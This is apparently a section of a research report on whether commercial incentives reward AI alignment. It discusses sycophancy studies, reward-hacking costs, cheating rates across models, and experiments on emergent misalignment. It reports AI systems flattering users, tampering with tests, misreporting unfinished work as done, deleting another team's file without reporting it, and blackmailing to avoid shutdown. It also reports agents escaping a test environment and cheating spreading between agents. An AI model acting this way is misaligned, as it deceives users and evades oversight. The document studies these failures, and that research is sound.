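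The same company could face a negative tax on its first month of alignment work and a positive one on its last. Making a raw model follow instructions improves the product enormously, but making a good assistant refuse a few more dangerous requests improves it little for most customers and may make it worse. As in the race where only the last 20 percent of safety is taxed, the large benefit of the early work gives a developer no reason to do the next piece.

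### AE Studio's case for a negative tax

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, has argued that alignment work can make AI systems more capable and that researchers should look for methods that do. Its main example is RLHF, which made GPT-4 both safer and far more useful than the raw model. The leading developers all adopted RLHF, mostly because they couldn't compete without it. AE Studio hopes researchers will find methods that remove the worst dangers and also improve products so much that even a company with no interest in safety has to use them. It compares alignment to solar power, which people once paid extra for on ethical grounds and which became cheap after decades of investment.

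AE Studio calls RLHF imperfect, doubts that it will work for much more capable systems, and accepts that some decisions will still involve a tradeoff between performance and safety. Even with these caveats, its examples are too weak to support its argument.

Anthropic's 2022 paper (Bai et al.) found that alignment training with RLHF made models more capable, but only the larger models, and only when the prompt contained no worked examples.

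AE Studio also published a list of ten recent papers as evidence that alignment improves performance. One of them, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), mostly found the opposite. RLHF substantially lowered models' scores on standard tests, and the loss grew as the models scored higher on the reward learned from human preferences. The most efficient remedy was to average the model's parameters from before and after RLHF, which gives up some alignment to recover some ability. Averaging only the lower layers improved both alignment and ability, so the trade-off isn't fixed.

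Another example is OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that was about four times better than its predecessor at resisting one set of attempts to get harmful answers. AE Studio credits a method that rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, but OpenAI's documentation for o1 did not say whether the company had used it. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training without safety training made harmful answers much more common, so better reasoning may help a model apply safety rules, but the model still has to be trained on those rules.

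The main reply to AE Studio is that much of this work is ordinary product development. Several papers on its list concern better mathematical reasoning or better answers from retrieved documents, which companies would pursue even without concerns about alignment. Even for RLHF, usefulness and alignment overlap, because a model that ignores its user's instructions has neither. GPT-4's gains in both over its raw version are therefore largely the same improvement. Critics would instead compare RLHF that rewards only helpfulness with RLHF that also rewards harmlessness. They expect the first to produce the more capable model, which would mean that training for harmlessness still reduces capability.

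This objection depends partly on how alignment is defined. If it includes doing what users intend, RLHF is clearly alignment work, and it clearly made products more valuable. AE Studio can also argue that a method's origin matters less than whether companies adopt it. But the critics' comparison is the right one for predicting a race, because no serious competitor is considering selling a raw model. Competitors still have to decide whether to do additional safety work, and the evidence suggests that the alignment tax on that work ranges from roughly zero to large, depending on how well the developer does it.

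AE Studio observes that everybody had to adopt RLHF. This also makes RLHF a poor example of alignment work that eases a race, since an improvement that every company shares doesn't lengthen any company's lead.

### Scores, preferences and finished work

People arguing about whether the alignment tax is positive or negative often switch between three measurements without saying so. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. User preference is how often people choose the model's answers over another model's. Success on real tasks means the customer's work was done properly, which may become clear only months later.

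Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but InstructGPT scored worse on several benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of public benchmark tasks, and contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the two resulting models 78 and 79 percent of the time. This is likely because benchmarks tend to use tasks with answers that a computer can mark. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. A fall of a few points in reading comprehension might therefore have had almost no effect on OpenAI's sales.

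Preference is also a flawed measure of usefulness. The contractors didn't know what a customer planned to do with an answer, and they agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time. They were also instructed to reward humility, which may be why InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

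A model can also learn to score higher with a reward model without improving at anything else. To measure this, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot using one reward model and scored its answers with both. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples, then diverged, with the reward model used in training giving the higher score. Bai and colleagues describe such failures as a form of reward hacking.

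Reward hacking in a coding product directly harms customers, so developers have good commercial reasons to fix it, whatever the fix does for alignment more widely. They also advertise their progress. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it said that they were 65 percent less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks especially prone to such behaviour. This is a relative reduction on selected tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the new models cheated in ordinary use or how much more of their work succeeded.

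Fixing reward hacking can lower a model's benchmark score even as it makes the model more useful. In a hypothetical example, an old model passes the tests on 80 of 100 programming tasks, 15 of them by tampering with the tests. Its replacement passes 73, only 3 of them by tampering. The benchmark score falls by 7 points, but the number of working programs rises from 65 to 70. Customers will pay more for the new model if they run the programs, but will prefer the old one if they look only at the test results.

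## Do buyers reward aligned behaviour or the appearance of it?

Developers rarely find out whether a customer's program still worked a year later. They use ratings, usage and sales to decide what to train for and what to charge. If those measures favour a model that only seems honest or reliable, alignment work can pay for itself and still produce the wrong behaviour.

Sycophancy is the simplest example, because the person the model misleads is also the person who rates its answers.

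### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account of how the update came to be released.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

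Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, and measures such as their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. OpenAI's standard evaluations also mostly looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it despite their unease because users liked it.

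Users' reactions also helped expose the mistake. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days after the release before it acted. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant can't tell that everybody else hears the same unless they compare conversations, and a small test gives users little chance to do that.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation for the model's sycophancy, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user tests look good. Keeping that promise will sometimes mean withholding a model that customers appear to want, and OpenAI could lose sales if its rivals don't do the same.

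A few months later, in August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing the older model as a friend, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. The episode shows that a model's manner can matter enough to paying customers to reverse a product decision. It is weaker evidence that customers like flattery than it may seem, because OpenAI had already withdrawn the most sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and people who complain about losing a product may miss its warmth or simply be used to it.

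### How much people prefer flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this preference in two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a personal conflict and imagined being the person asking for advice. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose users had judged that person to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that sided with either the person or the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to either justify or condemn the participant's actions.

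The table gives the difference that sycophancy made to participants' average answers.

| | Reading a reply | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |

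Participants preferred the model that gave them worse advice, at least in the first experiment, which had an independent judgement of who was at fault. They also described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the other model. So they were rewarding what looked to them like honest advice, rather than knowingly choosing flattery. Cheng and colleagues suggest that participants' preferences might change if they could see the sycophancy.

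The live experiment probably overstates the commercial advantage of sycophancy. It compared a flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", even though the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. A balanced adviser might have done better than the condemning one. Both experiments also measured people's stated intentions after a single interaction, not whether they came back or paid.

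Even a mild preference can have a large effect once a developer trains on it. Suppose users choose a flattering answer over a frank one with probability p. A reward model that fits their choices will score the flattering answer higher by ln(p/(1 − p)). RLHF usually also penalises the chatbot for moving away from its starting behaviour. If the training fully succeeds, the odds of a flattering answer become

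new odds = old odds × (p/(1 − p))^k,

where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose 55 percent of users prefer flattery, the chatbot starts out flattering people half the time, and k is 10. The odds rise from 1 to about 7.4, so the chatbot now flatters people 88 percent of the time. Almost half of the users wanted frank answers, but they seldom get them.

The calculation assumes that nothing else in the reward discourages flattery. Developers can add a signal that does, as OpenAI had done, but they decide how strong it is, and user ratings will work against it.

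Sycophancy was common across the industry in 2025. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, all from cases where users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, so customers who wanted a franker adviser couldn't rely on finding one by switching to another large company.

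### What cheating costs a business

Businesses have less use for flattery. An agent that fakes a test result or leaks customer records costs them money. Automating office work may also eventually earn developers more than chatbots do, so the hope that the market will reward alignment depends mainly on these buyers.

Reward Hacking in the Wild, the project behind *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has published 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, which it collected from programmers' bug reports and online forums and sorted with an AI classifier. About 79 percent of the incidents did no real damage or caused losses that users could recover. Another 17 percent were expensive to recover from, and 3 percent caused irreversible or critical harm. The most common specific complaint, in 43 percent of reports, was overeagerness. Destructive actions appeared in 17 percent and reward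 hacking in 6 percent.

Nobody has verified these reports, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than a small annoyance. They also can't report what they didn't notice, so reward hacking's low share of the reports could mean that it is rare in ordinary work or that customers seldom detect it.

The difference matters for what a developer can charge. Suppose a finished task is worth V to a business, and cheating destroys that value and causes further damage L. The model cheats at rate r when it has an opportunity, a fraction f of tasks offer one, and the business notices a fraction d of the cheating. The cost of cheating that the business knows about is then

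d × f × r × (V + L)

per task. With invented numbers, let V and L be $10 each, r be 50 percent and f be 1 in 50. Cheating actually costs the business 20 cents per task. If it notices only a fifth of the cheating, it knows about 4 cents.

A developer that halved the cheating rate would save this customer 10 cents per task but could charge only 2 cents more. It could charge the same 2 cents more for a model that cheated just as often but hid it well enough to halve d. The developer wouldn't have to intend this. If it penalises the cheating that customers complain about, training may reduce cheating in general or only the kind that people catch.

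Even specialists struggle to detect cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that testers usually rely on human inspection or AI judges, which can both be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect with certainty when an agent uses one. A business can't easily do that with its real work. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to review all of a model's reasoning and actions in its cyber tests, but treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. For a business without such tools, honest completion of a task can be close to a credence quality, meaning one that buyers can't verify even after using the product.

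There is little direct evidence that businesses pay more for models that cheat less. The best evidence would come from comparing the prices of equally capable models with different cheating rates, or from tracking what customers did after a failure. Total usage is a poor substitute because it also changes with new releases, prices and free offers. Without such studies, the best available clue is how much models on sale at the same time differ in how often they cheat.

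### Gray Swan's tracker

AI agents differ greatly in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. On December 1, 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on such tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

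| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If these rates applied to all of a business's work, the worst models should be almost impossible to sell. With V and L at $10 each, Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating would cost the business $12.56 per task. That is more than the task is worth, so the business would be better off not using the model even if it were free. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating would cost it 16 cents per task.

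But the gap shrinks quickly under other assumptions. If only 1 task in 50 offers an opportunity to cheat, the difference between the two models is about 25 cents per task, and a lower price could make up for it. If the business also notices only a fifth of the cheating, the difference it knows about is 5 cents. The same spread could therefore arise because well-informed buyers rarely face the problem, or because buyers face it often but rarely notice. Buyers also use models for different jobs, and some, such as quickly summarising an email, give a model little reason to cheat.

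Comparing models from the same company is informative because they share its reputation and much the same legal exposure. Cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, and its Gemini 4 models all cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheats in 4.1 percent of runs, compared with 14.1 percent for Opus 5. So developers can sell models with very different cheating rates, and they can also greatly reduce cheating from one model to another.

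This improvement fits the optimistic view, published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), that competition to release new models creates powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. But customers may not be the main cause, because cheating also wastes a developer's computing power and spoils its evaluations. OpenAI had a further reason to act after July 2026, when its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool the test's scorer.

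Buyers chose these models before Gray Swan published the tracker's results. The spread therefore comes from a market where developers supplied most of the safety data. If the developers of the worst models now lose business customers or have to cut prices, that would be much better evidence of demand for honesty than the spread is. Developers might also respond by training their models to do well on tests of this kind, though Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to prevent training on the exact tasks.

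The order of the leading models is uncertain. Faisal reports that the 4.1 percent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 has a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent, which includes some rivals' scores, though not those of Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for the public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. Rogero cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that the older Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one programming test.

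A model that scores well on tests for cheating will not necessarily behave well in other respects. Google's newest models cheat more than the best-scoring models, but are among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A bank whose agents read emails from strangers might reasonably choose one of them over a model that cheats less.

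When businesses run many agents together, cheating can spread between them, which tests of single agents don't measure. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 percent did so when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had succeeded. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

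Small differences between models can therefore matter more to these buyers than to someone using one agent. If each of 20 agents independently has a 4.1 percent chance of cheating first, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one will. At 0.8 percent, the chance is 15 percent. A business that tries a single agent and finds it honest may not discover this risk until it deploys a whole team.

### Four kinds of buyer

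Demand for alignment depends on who is buying. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides AI companies' sources of revenue into consumers, businesses, governments and the companies' own use of their models. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) draws on desk research and dozens of confidential interviews, including with AI developers, investors and government officials. It describes plausible incentives but does not measure what buyers pay for.

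CNAS expects consumers to know much less than developers about the products they use, and expects some of the harm to fall on other people. The sycophancy experiments fit this well. The flattering model made people less willing to apologise in the conflicts they discussed, which hurts a friend or relative who never chose the chatbot. Consumers reward answers that please them and seem fair, but they may still punish flattery when it becomes obvious, as some did in April 2025.

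CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more cautious. This is plausible for businesses when mistakes are expensive and somebody checks the work. Businesses that see only the finished product will reward an agent whose work looks complete. As agents take on longer tasks, more businesses may see only the finished product, unless they also buy better ways to check the work.

Governments can demand evidence that ordinary customers can't, and CNAS recommends that they use their purchases to create demand for safe systems. But governments don't always appear so cautious. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. This public failure of alignment did not stop the US Defense Department from announcing, six days later, contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers, including xAI, Grok's maker. Officials had presumably negotiated the contracts before the posts, and they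 may have expected to control how the military used the model.

The fourth buyer is the developer itself. A company that uses its own agents for research suffers from their mistakes, can read their full records and employs people who know how models cheat. It should therefore reward honest work more accurately than any outside customer, as long as cheating affects its own results. But outsiders see little of this internal use, and CNAS warns that it may create risks of misuse and misalignment that governments find difficult to manage. It recommends requiring companies to report the most serious risks to governments. If developers come to earn more by using their best models than by selling them, customers will have less influence over how those models behave.

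## Does the alignment work that sells also solve the problems that do not?

Developers have commercial reasons to stop their models from deleting files and faking test results. If the same work also made models less likely to hide goals, or to cheat where nobody checks, competition would produce much of the safety that customers never ask for. How much it would help depends on how the alignment that sells combines with the alignment that doesn't. The two might add, so that each improves safety on its own, or multiply, so that weakness in either undermines the whole. They might also interact, so that progress on one makes the other easier.

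Some people think developers will have to solve the harder problems whatever customers want, because nobody will let them release a powerful system otherwise.

### Proof as a condition of release

In 2023 the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that alignment could become the binding constraint on deploying advanced AI. A company might build a powerful system and then be unable to release it because it couldn't show that the system was safe. In his view, even a company that cared only about winning should therefore invest much more in alignment.

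In this argument, the pressure comes more from governments, boards, employees and the press than from customers. If serious experts said publicly that a system might kill everyone, its developer couldn't release it, just as a drug company couldn't sell a pill with a similar risk. Aschenbrenner's precedent was COVID-19, which most people ignored in February 2020, a few weeks before the United States locked down. The response to AI might be just as clumsy, but Aschenbrenner expected it to be strong enough to block releases. The argument also applies to risks short of extinction, since a company could hardly deploy a system throughout the economy if it couldn't ensure that it would obey the law.

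Existing methods wouldn't provide the proof, because they rely on people to recognise bad behaviour. When a system writes 100,000 lines of code that nobody can follow, people can't tell which parts to penalise. The developer could say only that its system was probably safe, and Aschenbrenner doubted that anyone would accept that assurance.

The pressure can matter even if it isn't certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release is worth $100 billion and there is an even chance that society will demand proof of safety. A developer without proof can expect $50 billion and a developer with it can expect the full amount, so the proof is worth $50 billion even if it doesn't improve the product. In the extended race model, the tax rate τ on this work becomes negative, because the work helps a team win even though no customer would pay for it.

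For this to happen, the outsiders must be strict and well informed. If they accept weak evidence, developers will supply it. They may not even be strict about failures that everyone can see, as the US Defense Department's contract with Grok's maker suggests. A barrier to release also doesn't affect systems that a company uses only for its own research. One response to Aschenbrenner was that governments would eventually have to regulate development as well as deployment, which is much harder.

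### A deceptive model looks like a good product

Another critic replied that commercial pressure leads developers to make systems that *appear* to do what users want. That pressure will probably prevent embarrassments like Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in early 2023, but the techniques used may not work on more powerful systems. Developers who solve the problems that block sales could come to believe they have solved the others too. The critic expected companies to fund the profitable research anyway, and so wanted everyone else to draw attention to the other research.

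Aschenbrenner's defenders answered that governments and standards bodies could use much better tests than ordinary customers do. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether outsiders will be able to tell if a model is aligned or only appears to be. This matters most for scheming and for work that humans can't judge.

Customers get the same service from a scheming model as from an aligned one and pay the same price, so the developer earns nothing by replacing the scheming model with an aligned one. Superhuman work poses a problem even if the model is hiding nothing. If it proposes a research programme that no expert can follow, people can judge only how convincing the proposal seems, and rewarding convincing proposals trains the model to be convincing.

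Suppose 60 of 100 candidate models have faults that customers would notice, 36 are aligned and 4 are scheming. A developer that discards the 60 is left with 40 models, of which 4 are scheming. A customer's chance of getting an aligned model rises from 36 to 90 percent, but the chance of getting a scheming one also rises, from 4 to 10 percent. More testing of the same kind won't lower the chance of getting a scheming model, because every remaining model passes.

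Customers might care more about scheming if researchers demonstrated it convincingly in the laboratory, but somebody would still need a test that a scheming model couldn't pass by behaving well.

### Fixing what people can see

A developer usually retrains a faulty model instead of discarding it, which can make the problem worse. In the example, suppose retraining fixes 50 of the 60 faulty models and teaches the other 10 to misbehave only where nobody looks. Then 14 of the 100 models are faulty, even though all of them seem fine.

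Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, bases a general argument on this possibility. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that works for AI, Wentworth thinks humanity will probably survive, because people can correct problems they can see. Wentworth concludes that the dangerous cases are mostly those where this process fails, and that people trying to reduce the danger should concentrate on them.

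Wentworth compares RLHF to a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors, but they stop the software from reporting the rest. The dashboard looks better, but customers gradually get a worse product. In RLHF, people reward answers that look good to them, so training favours whatever mistakes they systematically overlook. This can happen even if the model is neither intelligent nor deceptive.

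People may also fail to ask the right question. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and nobody thinks to ask whether it can easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real case, which made engines run more smoothly. Its harm took decades to become clear, so laboratory tests of the engines would never have revealed it, and customers were satisfied throughout.

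One objection is that companies have always given employees reasons to hide problems, and humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that people with twentieth-century abilities would have found it hard to wipe out humanity even by accident, which may not be true of advanced AI. This is a fair reply, but the argument identifies where the danger would lie without showing how likely it is. The argument's strength depends on how often training hides a fault instead of fixing it, and experience with recent models gives some indication of that.

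### Work that only looks finished

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that on large, hard-to-check tasks, AI models tend to oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. This behavior is harder to notice than a crash but much easier to notice than scheming.

Greenblatt once asked Claude Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so it could be interrupted partway through. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It presented this as an "additive approach" that kept the old code for compatibility. Greenblatt had to ask directly whether it had made the change before it said it hadn't.

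Using a second AI as a reviewer helps, but a misleading write-up can fool the reviewer too, sometimes even when it has been told to look for the exact kind of cheating that took place. On some very hard tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. Greenblatt blames training in which the grader often can't distinguish good work from work that looks good, and suspects that the models learned bad habits and aren't carrying out a plan. Models usually admit the problem when asked, so in Wentworth's terms these faults have become less visible but not invisible.

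This is one expert's experience, mostly with two Anthropic models. Greenblatt gives models unusually difficult tasks and lets them run unsupervised for a long time, and expects that people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming see much less of this.

Commercial pressure should fix much of it. Greenblatt gives a 70 percent chance that by April 2027 the behaviour will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and a 45 percent chance that it will be virtually eliminated by then. Both forecasts are for tasks about as hard to check as Greenblatt's own, as close to the limit of what the models can do, and as far from the uses Anthropic mainly trains for.

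Greenblatt also thinks that similar misalignment will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, no program can check the answer, and checking may be nearly as hard as doing the work. Working out how to align superhuman AI is such a task, and developers may soon hand much of it to AI. In one possible future, which Greenblatt calls "Slopolis", highly capable AIs do work that looks good but is poor whenever people can't easily judge it.

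Even if AI speeds up all research, it may speed up capability work more than safety work. In the earlier example, the company has a three-week lead, which is enough time for three quarters of its four-week safety programme. If AI triples the speed of capability work but only doubles the speed of safety work, the rival can catch up in one week while the programme takes two, so the company can carry out only half of it.

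### Four ways to fix sloppy work

Companies that want AI to do their capability research will have to deal with much of this sloppiness. In an appendix on commercial incentives, Greenblatt describes four ways they might do so. The last column relates each to the three ways the kinds of alignment might combine.

| What companies might do | Effect on hard-to-check safety work | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
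| Collect better data on capability tasks that are fairly easy to verify | Possibly little improvement | Parts multiply |
| Concentrate on research goals that are easy to measure | None | Parts multiply |
| Develop ways to supervise tasks on which people mostly agree | Helps with some safety work, but not enough to hand all of it to AI | Cost falls a little |
| Find general methods that carry good behaviour over to new tasks | Mostly or fully solves the problem if the AIs aren't scheming | Cost falls |

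Only general methods would come close to solving the problem, and Greenblatt expects even these to achieve little against scheming by default. Companies may never need them, because they can choose whichever approach speeds up their own research most. Greenblatt concludes that commercial incentives "don't solve the problem but might help a bunch". That is a reason to persuade companies to move some effort from pure capability work to reducing sloppiness, and for safety researchers to concentrate on the tasks that are hardest to check.

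Greenblatt's definition of a commercial incentive leaves out public relations, outside pressure and the company's need to keep its staff happy. Aschenbrenner relies on those forces. So Greenblatt could be right that the market won't solve the hardest problems, and Aschenbrenner could also be right that governments and the public will force companies to try.

A commercial fix might also make the hidden problem worse. Some hard-to-check work becomes easier to judge later, so a company could train its models on delayed results, such as whether a strategy had clearly failed after six months. But Greenblatt warns that training on real use may teach models to care about longer-term success, including whether anyone ever discovers their cheating. A model that learned this would please customers more but also have more reason to deceive them. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, d would be positive,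 because gains in visible alignment would come at the expense of the hidden kind.

### The case that current models are fairly aligned

In the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company accepts most of this evidence and admits they probably underestimated the problem. But the employee also says that current models don't do several worse things that people once thought models this capable might do. These include planning how to get high scores by modelling their own training, pursuing harmful goals consistently across many situations, strategically subverting oversight or covering up mistakes, and secretly trying to influence the world beyond their task.

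The employee argues that if the worst problem today is a set of bad habits, that is good news, because habits are easier to detect and measure than strategic deception. The employee would move some effort from research on scheming to research on supervising difficult work. Scheming could still appear in more capable models, but perhaps only after AI can do much of the alignment research. The employee does not think current models are aligned well enough to take over that research.

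Greenblatt replies that the absence of scheming is weak evidence because it was hardly a surprise. In 2024, they would probably have put the chance of scheming at about 2 percent for models as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Greenblatt now thinks misalignment is technically easier to control at a given level of capability than they once did, but that companies are handling it less well. Perhaps a third of the risk comes from AIs that scheme before AI makes human researchers obsolete, and the rest comes later.

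Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, takes a similar position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

Later events have weakened one item on the employee's list. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions and have attacked real people's computer systems. These incidents make it harder to argue that current misalignment consists only of carelessness, though they don't show that any model has a hidden long-term goal.

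### Scores that rise by themselves

Researchers can test for spillover more directly by improving one kind of behaviour and measuring another. Ren and colleagues (2024) warned early on, in *Safetywashing*, that such measurements can mislead. They compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore build a larger model, do no extra safety work, and still report progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

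An optimist could read the same result as evidence that the parts add, since ordinary capability work seems to produce some safety as a by-product. That reading is reasonable where a benchmark measures something that matters for safety, such as whether a model understands an instruction correctly. But a model that understands more may also be better at recognising which answers a test rewards, and we can't tell from a higher score whether the model is safer or just better at taking the test.

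Ren and colleagues propose restricting the term "AI safety" in machine learning to research goals that are empirically separable from general progress in capability. This would exclude some of AE Studio's favourite examples of a negative alignment tax, which get much of their value from making models generally better. It wouldn't exclude everything customers pay for, because a model can become less likely to cheat without becoming more intelligent, and businesses benefit from models that cheat less.

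### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking is a promising place to look for spillover, because it is a defect in the product and may also affect the rest of a model's behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging safety research. Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced the effect in *Shallow Beliefs*.

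Jose and Stastny trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by making its program quit before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into it, and its instructions hinted at these tricks. They then put the trained models in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to prevent its company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In another, it could frame a human trader to expand its own role. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse across the whole set of situations than models that had not.

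Two remedies worked, and they have different implications for the race.

- **Closing the loopholes.** When Jose and Stastny repaired the tests so that the tricks failed, models didn't learn to cheat and showed less misalignment elsewhere. Customers would pay for this improvement, and it also prevents harm they would never have traced to it. This is the best evidence that the parts can add.
- **Changing what the cheating means.** Jose and Stastny told the model during training that passing the tests was its only goal and that reward hacking was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to. This technique, called inoculation prompting, does nothing for a customer who wants working code. But it prevents some of the less visible misalignment with a few words of text, which supports the case where the cost falls.

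A company that fixes only the loopholes its customers complain about may get less of the benefit, since cheating that nobody notices could still spread. The experiment was also extreme. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time, whereas a commercial model also learns from many tasks where cheating isn't rewarded.

The evidence on inoculation is also mixed. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit, and a separate 2025 Anthropic study found that longer training weakened the effect in some cases. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment behind triggers in the context. A model could then pass ordinary tests but misbehave when a trigger appears.

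Jose and Stastny mainly wanted to know whether a developer could protect a model in advance. Before teaching it to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model appeared to adopt this view, since its answers described reward hacking favourably even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its overall misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

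A buyer who questioned this model about its beliefs would have concluded that the training worked. The result fits the chain, in which one sound link does not strengthen another. It also shows that a visible success can come with a hidden loss, which is worse than we would expect from the chain.

### Teaching reasons

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem in Claude 4 mostly to gaps in its safety training. Nearly all of that training used ordinary conversations, which had been enough for chatbots but didn't prepare the model to act on its own with software tools.

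The alignment that had made chatbots acceptable to customers did not spill over to agents. When the researchers added tool descriptions to their conversational exercises, the models improved faster on the fictional dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use in the exercises.

Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways to fix the problem in Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

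| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
| More examples with reasons (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of correct behaviour helped surprisingly little until they included good reasons. Even examples in which the AI only advises a user who faces a dilemma matched the best result, with about 1/28 as much text. They also did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour.

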